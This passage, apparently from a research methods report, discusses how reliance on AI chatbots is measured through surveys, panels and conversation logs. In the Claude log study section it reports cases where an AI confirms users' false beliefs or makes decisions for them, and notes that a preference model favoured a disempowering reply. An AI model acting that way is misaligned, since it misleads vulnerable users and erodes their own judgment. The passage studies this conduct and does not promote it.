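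If people exaggerated their churchgoing by a constant amount, it would do little harm to a study of trends, but in San Francisco the exaggeration grew. Attendance at Mass in the archdiocese fell from 205,000 in 1961 to 107,000 in 1996, yet surveys in 1972 and 1996 found about the same proportion of Catholics saying that they went. In Britain, reported attendance was level from 1970 to the mid-1990s, while counted attendance fell by more than a third. People still saw themselves as churchgoers even though they went much less often.

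Hadaway and Marler expected that people would eventually identify less as churchgoers and feel less need to exaggerate their attendance. If that has happened, reported churchgoing may recently have fallen faster than actual churchgoing. Some of the decline in monthly attendance that Americans have reported since 1988 could then have happened earlier, when people were still overstating how often they went.

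### Misreporting AI use

People overstate how often they go to church because churchgoing is respectable, but students who use AI for their coursework have more reason to keep quiet about it. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 university students. About 60 percent said they used AI themselves, but the students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. Those peers are students too, so accurate answers would have produced roughly equal figures.

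The three researchers then asked undergraduates to explain the gap. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, the students mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. This makes under-reporting plausible, but the 30-point gap does not measure it, because students may also overestimate their peers' AI use, as the public broadcaster KQED pointed out. Beliefs about other people also depend on which people the question names. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), Americans thought that their friends, relatives and close colleagues used AI to write messages less than the general population did, so a survey that asked about "your close friends" might have produced a much smaller gap. *The Social Desirability Atlas* warns that indirect questions can confuse respondents or make a subject seem more sensitive.

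The direction of the error may also vary. In the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that employees might exaggerate their AI use because their employers want them to use it, and Imas agreed that context matters.

Comparing people's answers with their own behaviour avoids relying on guesses about other people. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude which roles they gave the chatbot most often, then had an AI model classify 140,834 messages from their chat histories. The eight roles included "decision-maker", where the user asks for a single course of action, and "deliberator", where the user asks for the relevant considerations without a verdict. As a group, participants ranked deliberator second and decision-maker third, but in their messages decision-maker came first and deliberator second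 to last. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their own most frequent role.

One participant wrote of asking AI what to think or do, "I knew I used it a lot, but not ..." Nearly all participants accepted the analysis as accurate. Some of the gap between what they believed and what the analysis found may still come from different understandings of the roles, since the researchers' human coders agreed with the classifier on only about 73 percent of messages. The participants were also paid volunteers who already used AI for personal matters. The decision-maker role covers both seeking advice and delegating judgment, because a request for a decision does not show whether the person followed the AI's answer.

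People can misjudge their use of AI even for trivial tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group how they would prefer to do a series of small tasks and had another group do them with a chatbot available. The first group said they would prefer to use AI for 33 percent of the tasks, while the second group used it for 47 percent. For the easiest versions, the first group preferred AI 20 percent of the time and the second used it 38 percent of the time. For five of the tasks, hardly anyone in the first group expected to use AI, but between 21 and 54 percent of the second group did. Those five tasks included adding 27 and 56 and answering the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several.

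The two groups were different people, so the experiment shows a mismatch between averages but cannot identify who misjudged themselves. Shame may have contributed, since few people like to admit needing help with a sum. People filling in a questionnaire also find it hard to foresee how tempting a chatbot will be when it is within reach.

### When embarrassment fades

As stigma fades, more people admit to using AI, so surveys can show growth even when use hasn't increased. If 20 percent of adults ask chatbots for personal advice but only half of them admit it, a survey will report 10 percent. If nine in ten of them admit it five years later, the survey will report 18 percent, although the true share is still 20 percent. Even if the true share had fallen to 15 percent, the reported share would have risen to 13.5 percent.

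Stigma can also create a false difference between generations. Suppose that 20 percent of both young and old people ask for such advice, but 90 percent of the young users and only half of the old ones admit it in a survey. The survey will show a gap of 8 points between the generations. If the young stay frank as they age, cohort replacement will raise the reported average for decades without any change in practice.

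*Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of students' writing, also notes that its data on reported use reflect the conditions in which people feel able to disclose it. A measure that doesn't rely on self-reports would help to separate disclosure from behaviour. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates monthly visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from February 2024 to March 2026. If reported use rose while such counts stayed level, a likely explanation would be that people had become more open about their use. However, visitor counts cannot show how many people came for advice about a marriage, and the OECD's counts exclude people who use only the apps.

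### Unease alongside use

Attitudes are easier to ask about than embarrassing habits, but they can conflict with what people do. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In Pew's February survey, 49 percent of adults used chatbots. If the October and February figures held at the same time, at least 13 percent of adults must both use chatbots and think AI is developing too fast. If people who hold that view were as likely as others to use chatbots, the figure would be 31 percent.

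A father can want AI development to slow down and, without contradicting himself, ask a chatbot tonight how to talk to his son. The poll question is about the industry, not about whether he would use a chatbot for a problem he has to deal with by morning.

People can also be uneasy about their own habits. After seeing the analysis of their messages, 23 of the 52 participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues said they used AI more than they would like. Only six leaned toward wanting an AI system to tell them what to do, while 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusions and the rest wanted a balance. Yet asking for a decision was the most common role in the group's messages, which a researcher who surveyed only their preferences would not have expected.

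### A hypothesis about the order of change

Following the research on religion, researchers could also measure reliance on AI in three parts: practice, importance, and belief and identity. For practice, they could use the question suggested earlier, about where people last turned for help, and ask whom they tried first. For importance, they could ask how far the answer people got settled the matter. Belief and identity need two questions, whether people see the AI system as a friend and whether they think it should decide such matters, because AI companionship and delegated judgment may spread separately. Researchers should also ask the same respondents parallel questions about friends and relatives.

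| Part | Religion | Reliance on AI | Reliance on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Attends services weekly | Asked an AI system first last time | Asked a friend or relative first last time |
| Importance | Calls religion very important | The AI system's answer settled the matter | The other person's answer settled the matter |
| Belief or identity | Identifies with a religion | Calls AI a friend, or thinks it should decide | Has someone with whom to discuss intimate matters |

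The hypothesis is that practice changes first, importance second, and belief or identity last. No study has yet tested this for AI.

One reason to expect practice to change before belief is that practice takes more effort. Like going to church, asking a friend about a quarrel takes time. It also requires both people to be free and the one who asks to admit to the quarrel. If people drop the part that takes effort first, they will consult their friends less often well before they say that friends matter less to them. The woman who argued with her sister would still truthfully say that she has someone to confide in. The European Social Survey's question about this is a promising baseline, but it might then be one of the last to show a change.

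With AI, practice would also change before belief, but for a different reason than in religion, where practice is the part that demands the most. People would start using AI first because it is easy. Asking a chatbot a question takes a minute and nobody else has to know, while calling the chatbot a friend may invite ridicule.

There are also good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Stolz and colleagues' theory describes how populations lose a practice over generations. It was not designed to explain adoption, and individuals are adopting AI within months. Belief could also come before practice. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had described AI in warmer terms before a conversation were more likely to ask it for an interpretation, a judgment or a decision, with odds 55 percent higher for each standard deviation of warmth. But earlier use may have produced the warmth, so the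 result is consistent with either order.

The sequence might also stop after the first step. People have used search engines for decades without regarding them as friends. Those who occasionally ask a chatbot for advice and consider it a tool could be moving toward heavier reliance, which would make them the counterpart of Voas's fuzzy believers, or they could just as easily have settled into a habit that suits them.

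A survey could begin to test the order fairly cheaply. Yes-or-no answers on practice, importance and belief give eight possible combinations, and a strict sequence allows only four: none, practice alone, practice with importance, and all three. If many people think AI should decide personal matters but never consult it, that would count against the hypothesis. Researchers should fix the cut-offs in advance, because a loose standard for practice and a strict one for belief would produce the expected sequence whatever people were doing. Comparing many countries at once would also be quick, but it would repeat the weak point of the research on religion, which treats differences between places as stages in time.

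To learn whether belief or practice changes first, researchers have to interview the same people more than once and see whether practice at one interview predicts belief at the next better than belief predicts later practice. With the respondents' permission, they could check some answers about practice against chat histories. The most informative respondents are those who have not yet asked a chatbot for personal advice, and there are likely to be fewer of them the longer researchers wait.

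## Panels that question the same people again

Suppose 10 percent of adults say in 2026 that they confide in a chatbot, and 10 percent say so again in 2028. They may be the same people both times, or everyone in the first group may have stopped while a different tenth of the population started. A repeated cross-section would give the same two figures in either case, but researchers can distinguish the two cases with a panel. With a third wave, they can also see whether each person's change lasted.

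### Active updating and settled dispositions

Sociologists disagree about how often adults change in a lasting way. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned the disagreement into two models of how a person answers the same question in successive waves. In the *active updating* model, she starts from her previous answer and adds whatever has influenced her since:

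answer now = previous answer + new influences.

In the *settled dispositions* model, she has a baseline that formed before the study began, and events only push her off it for a while:

answer now = baseline + temporary influences.

Under active updating, a divorce or a persuasive friend changes every later answer, whereas under settled dispositions the effect is gone by the next wave. The settled model doesn't require firm opinions, because it can also fit someone who barely understands a question and answers very differently each time, as long as her answers vary around the same point.

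To compare the models, Kiley and Vaisey predict each person's third answer from the first two:

predicted answer in wave 3 = α + φβ × (answer in wave 2) + (1 − φ)β × (answer in wave 1).

Here φ is the share of the weight that goes to the more recent answer. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and is near zero if people answer at random. α is a constant.

A hypothetical respondent, Anna, rates from 1 to 7 how likely she is to take a personal problem to a chatbot first, answering 2 in 2026 and 6 in 2028. With α at 0 and β at 1, the prediction for 2030 is 2 + 4φ. If Anna has a settled disposition, her two answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best guess is their average, 4, which means φ is 0.5. If she has changed permanently, her 2026 answer is out of date and the best guess is 6, which means φ is 1.

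From the first two waves alone, researchers can't tell whether Anna changed her habits or was interviewed during an unusual week in 2026 or 2028, so the test needs at least three waves. One person's third answer is weak evidence, so they estimate φ from the whole sample.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of adults three times each between 2006 and 2014, about two years apart. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second waves. If all 257 had only varied around an unchanged opinion, about half, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

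That count is probably too low, because some people who really changed their minds are among the 129. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, the number who kept the new answer would also have been 147. But 37 people are under 2 percent of the sample, and this question had a higher φ (0.62) than three quarters of the others. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of them there was no evidence of updating.

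Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the comparison with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 three-wave data sets for the same 183 questions. A settled model fitted best in 71 percent of the data sets and an updating model in 16 percent. In the rest, the fits were too similar to choose between the models.

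Habits that involve other people changed more durably than opinions. Updating fit better than settled dispositions in 50 percent of the data sets on religious behaviour, such as churchgoing, and 41 percent of those on socialising. Someone who starts going to church or to a bar makes friends there who keep her coming. Settled dispositions fit better in 91 percent of the data sets on trust in other people. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home showed updating in all three groups. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

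The 71 percent needs careful reading because each analysis in the earlier paper rested on at most a few thousand people, and those in the later one on fewer. If 1 percent of 1,200 respondents change permanently, a statistical test can easily miss those twelve people. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that they can detect whether there is any lasting change, but not what share of people it involves.

φ can mislead research on AI in two ways. If everyone's answer rises by one point and stays there, the constant α absorbs the rise and φ does not reflect it. A country in which all adults came to rely on chatbots a little more could therefore look settled. φ can also make people look more changeable when the thing they are judging has changed. The question with the highest φ was about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. φ was 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews fell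 on either side of Barack Obama's arrival in office, and 0.57 in the group whose interviews all took place under Obama. It was higher in the first group because there was a new president to judge, rather than because people had become more changeable. Confidence in chatbots would probably show plenty of updating for the same reason, since chatbots change between waves.

### Lersch's reply

Four years is a short time to look for lasting change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used six long-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. Some questions ran for 36 years. Lersch fitted a model in which each person had their own straight line, which could slope up or down over the years, and compared it with the settled dispositions and active updating models. The sloping lines fitted best for 297 measures, settled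 dispositions for 112, and active updating for none.

Lersch concluded that people keep changing throughout their lives, but the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If half the population agrees with some statement and everyone shifts by that much toward agreement, the share who agree rises from 50 to about 53 percent. Generational replacement at the pace worked out earlier, half a point a year, would move it by five percentage points over the same ten years.

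Kiley, Vaisey and others then argued that the two camps disagreed less than they seemed to. Both had been sorting questions by whether people's answers changed, and with enough people and enough years, nearly every question shows some change. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues instead measure how much people change. They fit a line to each person's answers, as Lersch did, and divide the variation in answers into three parts: lasting differences between people, movement along each person's line, and fluctuation. If these make up 60, 6 and 34 percent of the variation, individual change accounts for 6 of the 66 points that are not fluctuation, or 9 percent.

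That is close to the median of 9.4 percent across 609 questions from seven panels, none of which exceeded 26 percent. Confidence in particular leaders, satisfaction with life and current finances were near the top, while religious identification and views on gender roles were near the bottom. Unlike φ, this measure includes change that everybody makes together, so it is better suited to studying AI. But it assumes that people change at a steady rate, and someone who starts using a chatbot daily and keeps doing so has changed all at once.

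*Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey, 2023) used a stricter definition of lasting change. With up to 17 waves of data, it counted people as changed only if they crossed the midpoint of an agree–disagree scale and did not cross back. People who crossed more than once were counted as vacillating. Under a similar rule, a person who repeatedly gave up chatbots and returned to them would count as vacillating, not as changing each time.

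Some opinions seem to stay stable even through large events in adult life. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, followed people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom through marriage, parenthood, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. None of these events had a substantive effect on their political orientations. It would therefore be surprising if asking a chatbot for recipes changed someone's politics, but this reasoning does not extend to someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every evening.

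### What the two views imply for AI

If adults' dispositions are mostly settled, chatbots will do little to change how today's fifty-year-olds think about friendship, trust or right and wrong. Change would come slowly, as people who grow up with chatbots replace older generations. A panel of adults could then run for years and find almost nothing while a large shift was on its way, so it would be better to follow young people. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, all the evidence of lasting change in whether people trust others came from respondents aged 30 or under.

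If adults themselves change, a social change could be well advanced within a few years, and a panel would be the best way to detect it. Chatbot use has already spread this way. In the Pew surveys described earlier, the share of American adults using chatbots rose from about a third to about half in two years. Only about 3 percent of the adult population is replaced in that time, so most of the new users must be people who were already adults when they took up the habit.

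Both views could be right about different things. The American panels found the most updating in practices, such as going to a bar, and the least in people's trust in others. Asking a chatbot for advice is also a practice. A panel that measured both advice-seeking and trust might find that advice-seeking changes quickly among adults of all ages, while trust hardly changes except among the young. That would fit the hypothesis that practice changes before belief. However, the evidence for settled dispositions comes from opinions that most respondents had held for a long time. Few people had a view about confiding in a machine before 2022, so they may have no long-held opinion to return to.

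### A year of loneliness and chatbots

Existing panels on AI are much shorter, and most concern AI companionship. Folk and Dunn (2026) ran the largest of them for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, following more than 2,000 adults for 12 months to find out whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or both.

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. In each of four waves, they reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes. These purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as conversation and company, so the measure mixes advice-seeking with AI companionship. Between 26 and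 30 percent reported some such use in each wave, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. When they used a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

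In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would not be expected to change it. This is plausible, but Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. There is also a statistical reason why a less stable measure might show an effect that a more stable one does not.

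### The cross-lagged model and its trouble

The usual tool for such two-way questions is the *cross-lagged panel model*. It predicts each variable from its own earlier value and the earlier value of the other:

loneliness now = *a* + *b* × earlier loneliness + *g* × earlier chatbot use + error

chatbot use now = *c* + *d* × earlier chatbot use + *h* × earlier loneliness + error.

The coefficients of interest are *g* and *h*. If *g* is positive, then among people who were equally lonely last time, those who used chatbots more are lonelier now. This does not by itself show that the chatbots made them lonelier. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) reports that a review of 270 articles in medical and psychological journals found that more than 90 percent of the models used for questions of this kind were cross-lagged.

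Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed with simulations that the method can produce spurious effects when people differ in stable ways. In an invented population, for example, lasting differences between people account for half the variation in loneliness scores and half the variation in chatbot use. The rest comes from ups and downs that have gone by the next wave. People who are usually lonelier also tend to use chatbots more (the usual levels have a correlation of 0.5), perhaps because both go with living alone, but neither loneliness nor chatbot use affects the other.

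A cross-lagged analysis of this population gives 0.13 standard deviations for both *g* and *h*. With 2,000 people, both would be highly significant, and a researcher might well report a vicious circle. These estimates arise because one loneliness score is an imperfect guide to how lonely someone usually is. Among people who gave the same score last time, the heavy chatbot users are more likely to be habitually lonely people who were having a good week. By the next wave they are back at their usual level, so the chatbot appears to have made them lonelier.

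With a more stable measure of loneliness, in which lasting differences between people make up 90 percent of the variation, the apparent effect of chatbot use on loneliness shrinks to 0.04, while the apparent effect of loneliness on chatbot use grows to 0.19. This resembles what Folk and Dunn found when they turned from emotional isolation to social connection, even though neither variable affects the other in the invented population. The difference between their two measures could therefore arise without any harm from chatbots, unless the analysis separates people's usual levels from their departures from those levels. The resemblance doesn't prove that their finding is an artefact.

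Within-person models are designed to do that. The best known, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, splits each score into the average for the wave, the person's stable distance from that average, and what is left over:

score = wave average + person's usual difference + departure this time.

The model then runs the cross-lagged equations only on each person's departures from their usual level. This tests whether a woman who uses chatbots more than she usually does is later lonelier than she usually is. In the invented population, the answer would correctly be no. The model needs at least three waves because two don't provide enough information to tell a usual level from a departure.

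The distinction can reverse a conclusion. Usami cites exercise as an example. People who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks than people who do not, yet a bout of intense exercise can bring one on. Usami also notes that the old and new models often disagree about the direction, size or even sign of an effect in the same data.

One methodologist argues against the older model in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, but the model still has defenders. *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports their argument that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences, which a within-person analysis sets aside.

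Within-person models can detect effects that rise and fall during a panel, but they are poor at detecting gradual social change that was complete before the first interview. A man might begin confiding in a chatbot in 2023 and drift away from his friends by 2024. In a panel that runs from 2025 to 2026, his chatbot use and loneliness would both be steadily high. A within-person model would remove both as part of his usual level, so his data would add nothing to the estimated effect. These models also don't remove the influence of causes that change during the study. A breakup could increase both loneliness and chatbot use in the same month, which is why Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events. Random assignment deals with this problem more directly, though usually for only a few weeks.

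### Two waves of Character.AI users

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people who already used a companion product. Between September 2024 and May 2026, they surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves.

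Use tended to deepen among the 331 people who were still using chatbots a year later. At the start, 173 of them described the relationship in terms of companionship, and at the end 217 did. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later and disclosed more to them, even when the analysis controlled for their earlier companionship use and disclosure. However, a quarter of the people who took part again had stopped using Character.AI.

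The paper's findings on well-being are weaker than its subtitle, which says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Use and well-being were linked only when both were measured at the second wave, after adjusting for earlier levels of each. That link could appear either because chatbot use made people unhappy or because people who became unhappy during the year turned to a chatbot for comfort.

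Zhang and colleagues also argue that chatbots lower well-being by displacing human company. People who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others were less happy. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second wave, so they cannot show that it fell. Someone who moved to a city where they knew nobody might see fewer people first and turn to a chatbot afterwards. The estimated effect through reduced company is also small, at 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of chatbot use.

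With two waves, the Character.AI panel cannot separate stable differences from change, and it could not have shown whether Anna's answer of 6 would last. The companionship question also changed. People first had to pick one main purpose, but a year later they rated each purpose separately. Folk and Dunn collected four waves, which is enough for Kiley and Vaisey's test. It would be worth running that test to see whether people who start using a chatbot for company continue.

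Attitudes to a new chatbot can form much faster than either panel could observe. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot that the researchers had built. By the third week, their perceptions of it were converging with their perceptions of their own companions. Because the participants already had AI companions, the study doesn't show how a person's first such relationship begins.

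### Who leaves, and what the questions do

In Folk and Dunn's study, 46 percent of participants completed all four waves. In the study of Character.AI users, 37 percent returned for the second wave. Losses on this scale do not ruin a panel if the people who leave resemble those who stay, but in the Character.AI study they did not. The odds of returning were 37 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity of use and 27 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of well-being, so the study disproportionately lost heavy users and happier people.

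When people drop out of a panel, the results can show a change that did not happen. Suppose 100 people in a panel of 1,000 use a chatbot every day. If 30 percent of the daily users and 60 percent of the others return for the second wave, it has 30 daily users among 570 people. Daily use seems to have fallen from 10 to about 5 percent, although nobody has changed how often they use the chatbot. Researchers can avoid this particular error by comparing only the people who answered both times, but that leaves them with 30 daily users to study instead of 100.

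Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction, which uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning and adjusts the results accordingly. It works less well when people drop out for reasons that arise after the first survey. If people who become absorbed in a chatbot during the year stop answering surveys, their first answers may not predict it. Vaisey and Kiley give a similar warning about their own data, that a panel will underestimate lasting change if the same hidden cause makes people both change and drop out.

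Most of the dropout in the Character.AI study occurred because about 60 percent of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. Participants who had completed many earlier tasks there were much more likely to return, so the second wave had a larger share of experienced survey-takers.

Repeated questioning can alter people's answers, and Kiley and Vaisey describe two ways this could happen. People may form an opinion because an interviewer asked for one, or go and find out more before the next wave, which would make a panel exaggerate lasting change compared with the rest of the population. They may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent, which would hide lasting change.

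Answering the same questions repeatedly can change how people in a panel think about their use of AI. Someone asked every four months how often they turn to a chatbot for company may decide they do it too often or, if they never have, wonder why not. The best safeguard is to put the same questions to a fresh sample in each wave of the survey. If people answering for the fourth time differ from comparable people answering for the first, the difference comes from repeated questioning or from dropout, and researchers can look at who dropped out to judge which.

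### Months of data, decades of change

Short intervals between waves leave people little time to change. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, repeated Kiley and Vaisey's test on about 400 people in Germany, with two or three months between waves. They found even less updating than in the American data, and note that the short gaps made change less likely. Folk and Dunn's waves were also close together, at four months apart.

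A year is also a short time to detect changes as slow as those Lersch measured. Following the same people makes small changes easier to detect, because each person is compared with herself. If answers from two waves have a correlation of 0.6, a panel of 979 people (the number who completed all four of Folk and Dunn's waves) has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of 0.08 standard deviations. With two fresh samples of that size, the change would have to be 0.13 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. But at the pace Lersch measured, 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, a change of 0.08 would take more than eleven years. Detecting one year of change at that pace would require a panel of about 128,000 people.

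Lersch's figures predate chatbots, which may well change people faster than those figures suggest. A one-year panel that finds no change in trust or friendship can rule out a sudden collapse, but it provides almost no evidence about a slow decline, especially one that happens as younger generations replace older ones.

New panels also have no data from before they began. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer, whose work the Association for Psychological Science describes in the same article, combined 22 studies in which people wore audio recorders. The number of words they spoke per day fell by an average of 338 a year between 2005 and 2019, before chatbots arrived. If a panel that began in 2024 found its members spending less time in conversation, it might only be recording the continuation of that decline.

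The household panels that Lersch used are better suited to this. The German panel has run since 1984, the Swiss since 1999 and the Australian since 2001, and such panels normally start interviewing the children in their households as they grow up. They already have years of answers about health, politics and social life from before ChatGPT was released. If interviewers now asked the same people how often they take personal problems to a chatbot, and whom they used to ask, researchers could compare the later lives of users and non-users who were similar before 2022. The answers about chatbots would still depend on people's memory of their own use.

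## Conversation logs and traces in public text

The companies that run chatbots have logs of the conversations, including requests that people forget or would be too embarrassed to mention in a survey. Outsiders rarely see these logs, so most published findings come from company staff, sometimes working with academics.

### Sorting conversations that nobody reads

Companies mostly use AI models to classify the conversations, because having employees read them would invade users' privacy, and employees could not read enough of them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio, Anthropic's tool for this, on 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude, all from one week in December 2025.

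A small model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as plain debugging, which left about 110,000. Following detailed written instructions, a larger model rated each of these on seven scales, from "none" to "severe". It also described what the user and the AI had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, leaving out identifying details. The researchers worked from the ratings and summaries.

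To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the same scales. The model gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one step 96 percent of the time. Coming within one step is an easy standard to meet, because a model that always answered "mild" would do so for everything except the severe cases. A sample of 50 conversations is also too small to reveal rare errors. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe, it would add 300 false cases, and even the most common kind of severe distortion came up only about 1,100 times.

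OpenAI also relies on automatic classification. OpenAI (2026) describes how it removes personal details from its public data series, Signals, reports only on large groups, and adds small random errors to the statistics. This last technique, differential privacy, prevents anyone from tracing a published figure back to a person. Because of these protections, a rare habit in a small group may never appear in the published figures.

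### Handing judgment to Claude

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how often conversations with Claude could disempower people. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their values. Two of the authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They rated three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that government agents are stalking her. It has value judgment distortion potential if she leaves moral judgments to Claude, such as whether her partner is a bad person. It has action distortion potential if she leaves decisions or actions that involve her values to Claude, such as what to write to a former boyfriend. The last two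 kinds come closest to delegated judgment.

Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. But the rates varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up some 40 percent of all use.

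The severe category leaves out most ordinary delegation. For action distortion, a severe rating required the user to hand over many decisions in different areas of life. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister had asked Claude which of them was in the wrong and accepted the answer, the conversation would probably have been rated mild, or at most moderate. She could do the same every week in a new conversation and never get a severe rating, because the model rated each conversation separately.

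For the same reason, the rates don't measure how many people delegate. Sharma and colleagues analysed 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, a little under 1 percent of the sample. Suppose each user has 100 conversations a year. About 59 percent of users would have at least one such conversation a year if these were spread at random across users, but only about 4 percent would if the users who had any averaged 20 each.

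Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential from actual distortion. They compare the potential kind to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which gives the doctor power over the patient but does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest. To find actual distortion, they looked for signs that users had acted on false beliefs or regretted following Claude's advice. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The study found no actual distortion of value judgments.

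They consider these figures a lower bound because people who regret a message seldom return to tell the chatbot. The method is also unsuited to detecting gradual changes that people like. For example, someone who adopts Claude's view of her sister and is content with it will not express regret.

Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Because companies use people's preferences to train their models, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial conversations. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

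One of their examples shows how fine the distinction can be. A tired user who has not eaten asks the AI to "just decide for me" what to do next. Two replies both tell the user to eat and then return to work, but one gives plain orders while the other hands the decision back. The researchers classify only the first as disempowering, and the preference model scored it higher. Letting a chatbot decide when to have lunch seems to do little harm, but letting it make such decisions all day could be harmful.

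### The rise from June 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time in conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. They used the same model to classify more than 500,000 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, so a change of classifier can't explain the trend. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

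Changes in the topics people brought to Claude cannot explain the whole rise in disempowerment potential. The six riskiest topics, which included mental health and personal relationships, made up a growing share of the rated conversations, but disempowerment potential also became more common within those topics.

The users may have changed too. The researchers also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as distress or isolation. Vulnerability increased the most. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives were steadily getting worse. People might have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people might have started giving feedback, but the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

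Better models could also change which conversations people rate. If Claude makes fewer mistakes in code, fewer programmers will click thumbs down, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample. The share of thumbs up rose from 76 percent in October 2024 to 84 percent a year later. If 6 percent of the liked conversations and 4 percent of the disliked ones had disempowerment potential throughout the year, that shift alone would have raised the total only from 5.5 to 5.7 percent. But the kinds of conversation within each group could have changed much more.

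Finally, the increase came around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues point out that it built up over several months, whereas a release alone would cause a sudden jump. A new model might still have attracted different users or gradually encouraged people to confide in it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the rise probably had several causes and do not attribute it to any one of them.

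They also found a correlation of 0.92 between how much people talked about mental health each month and the share of those conversations that had disempowerment potential. They describe this as consistent with users preferring such conversations, but it is weak evidence, because two quantities that both rise for a year will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

### How much of a rise comes from the mix

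Researchers can calculate the effect of a changing mix of topics. In this invented example, one risky topic becomes more popular and riskier, while the rate for all other topics stays the same.

| | Share of use, before | Rate, before | Share of use, after | Rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky topic | 20% | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| Everything else | 80% | 0.5% | 70% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | 1.4% | 100% | 2.15% |

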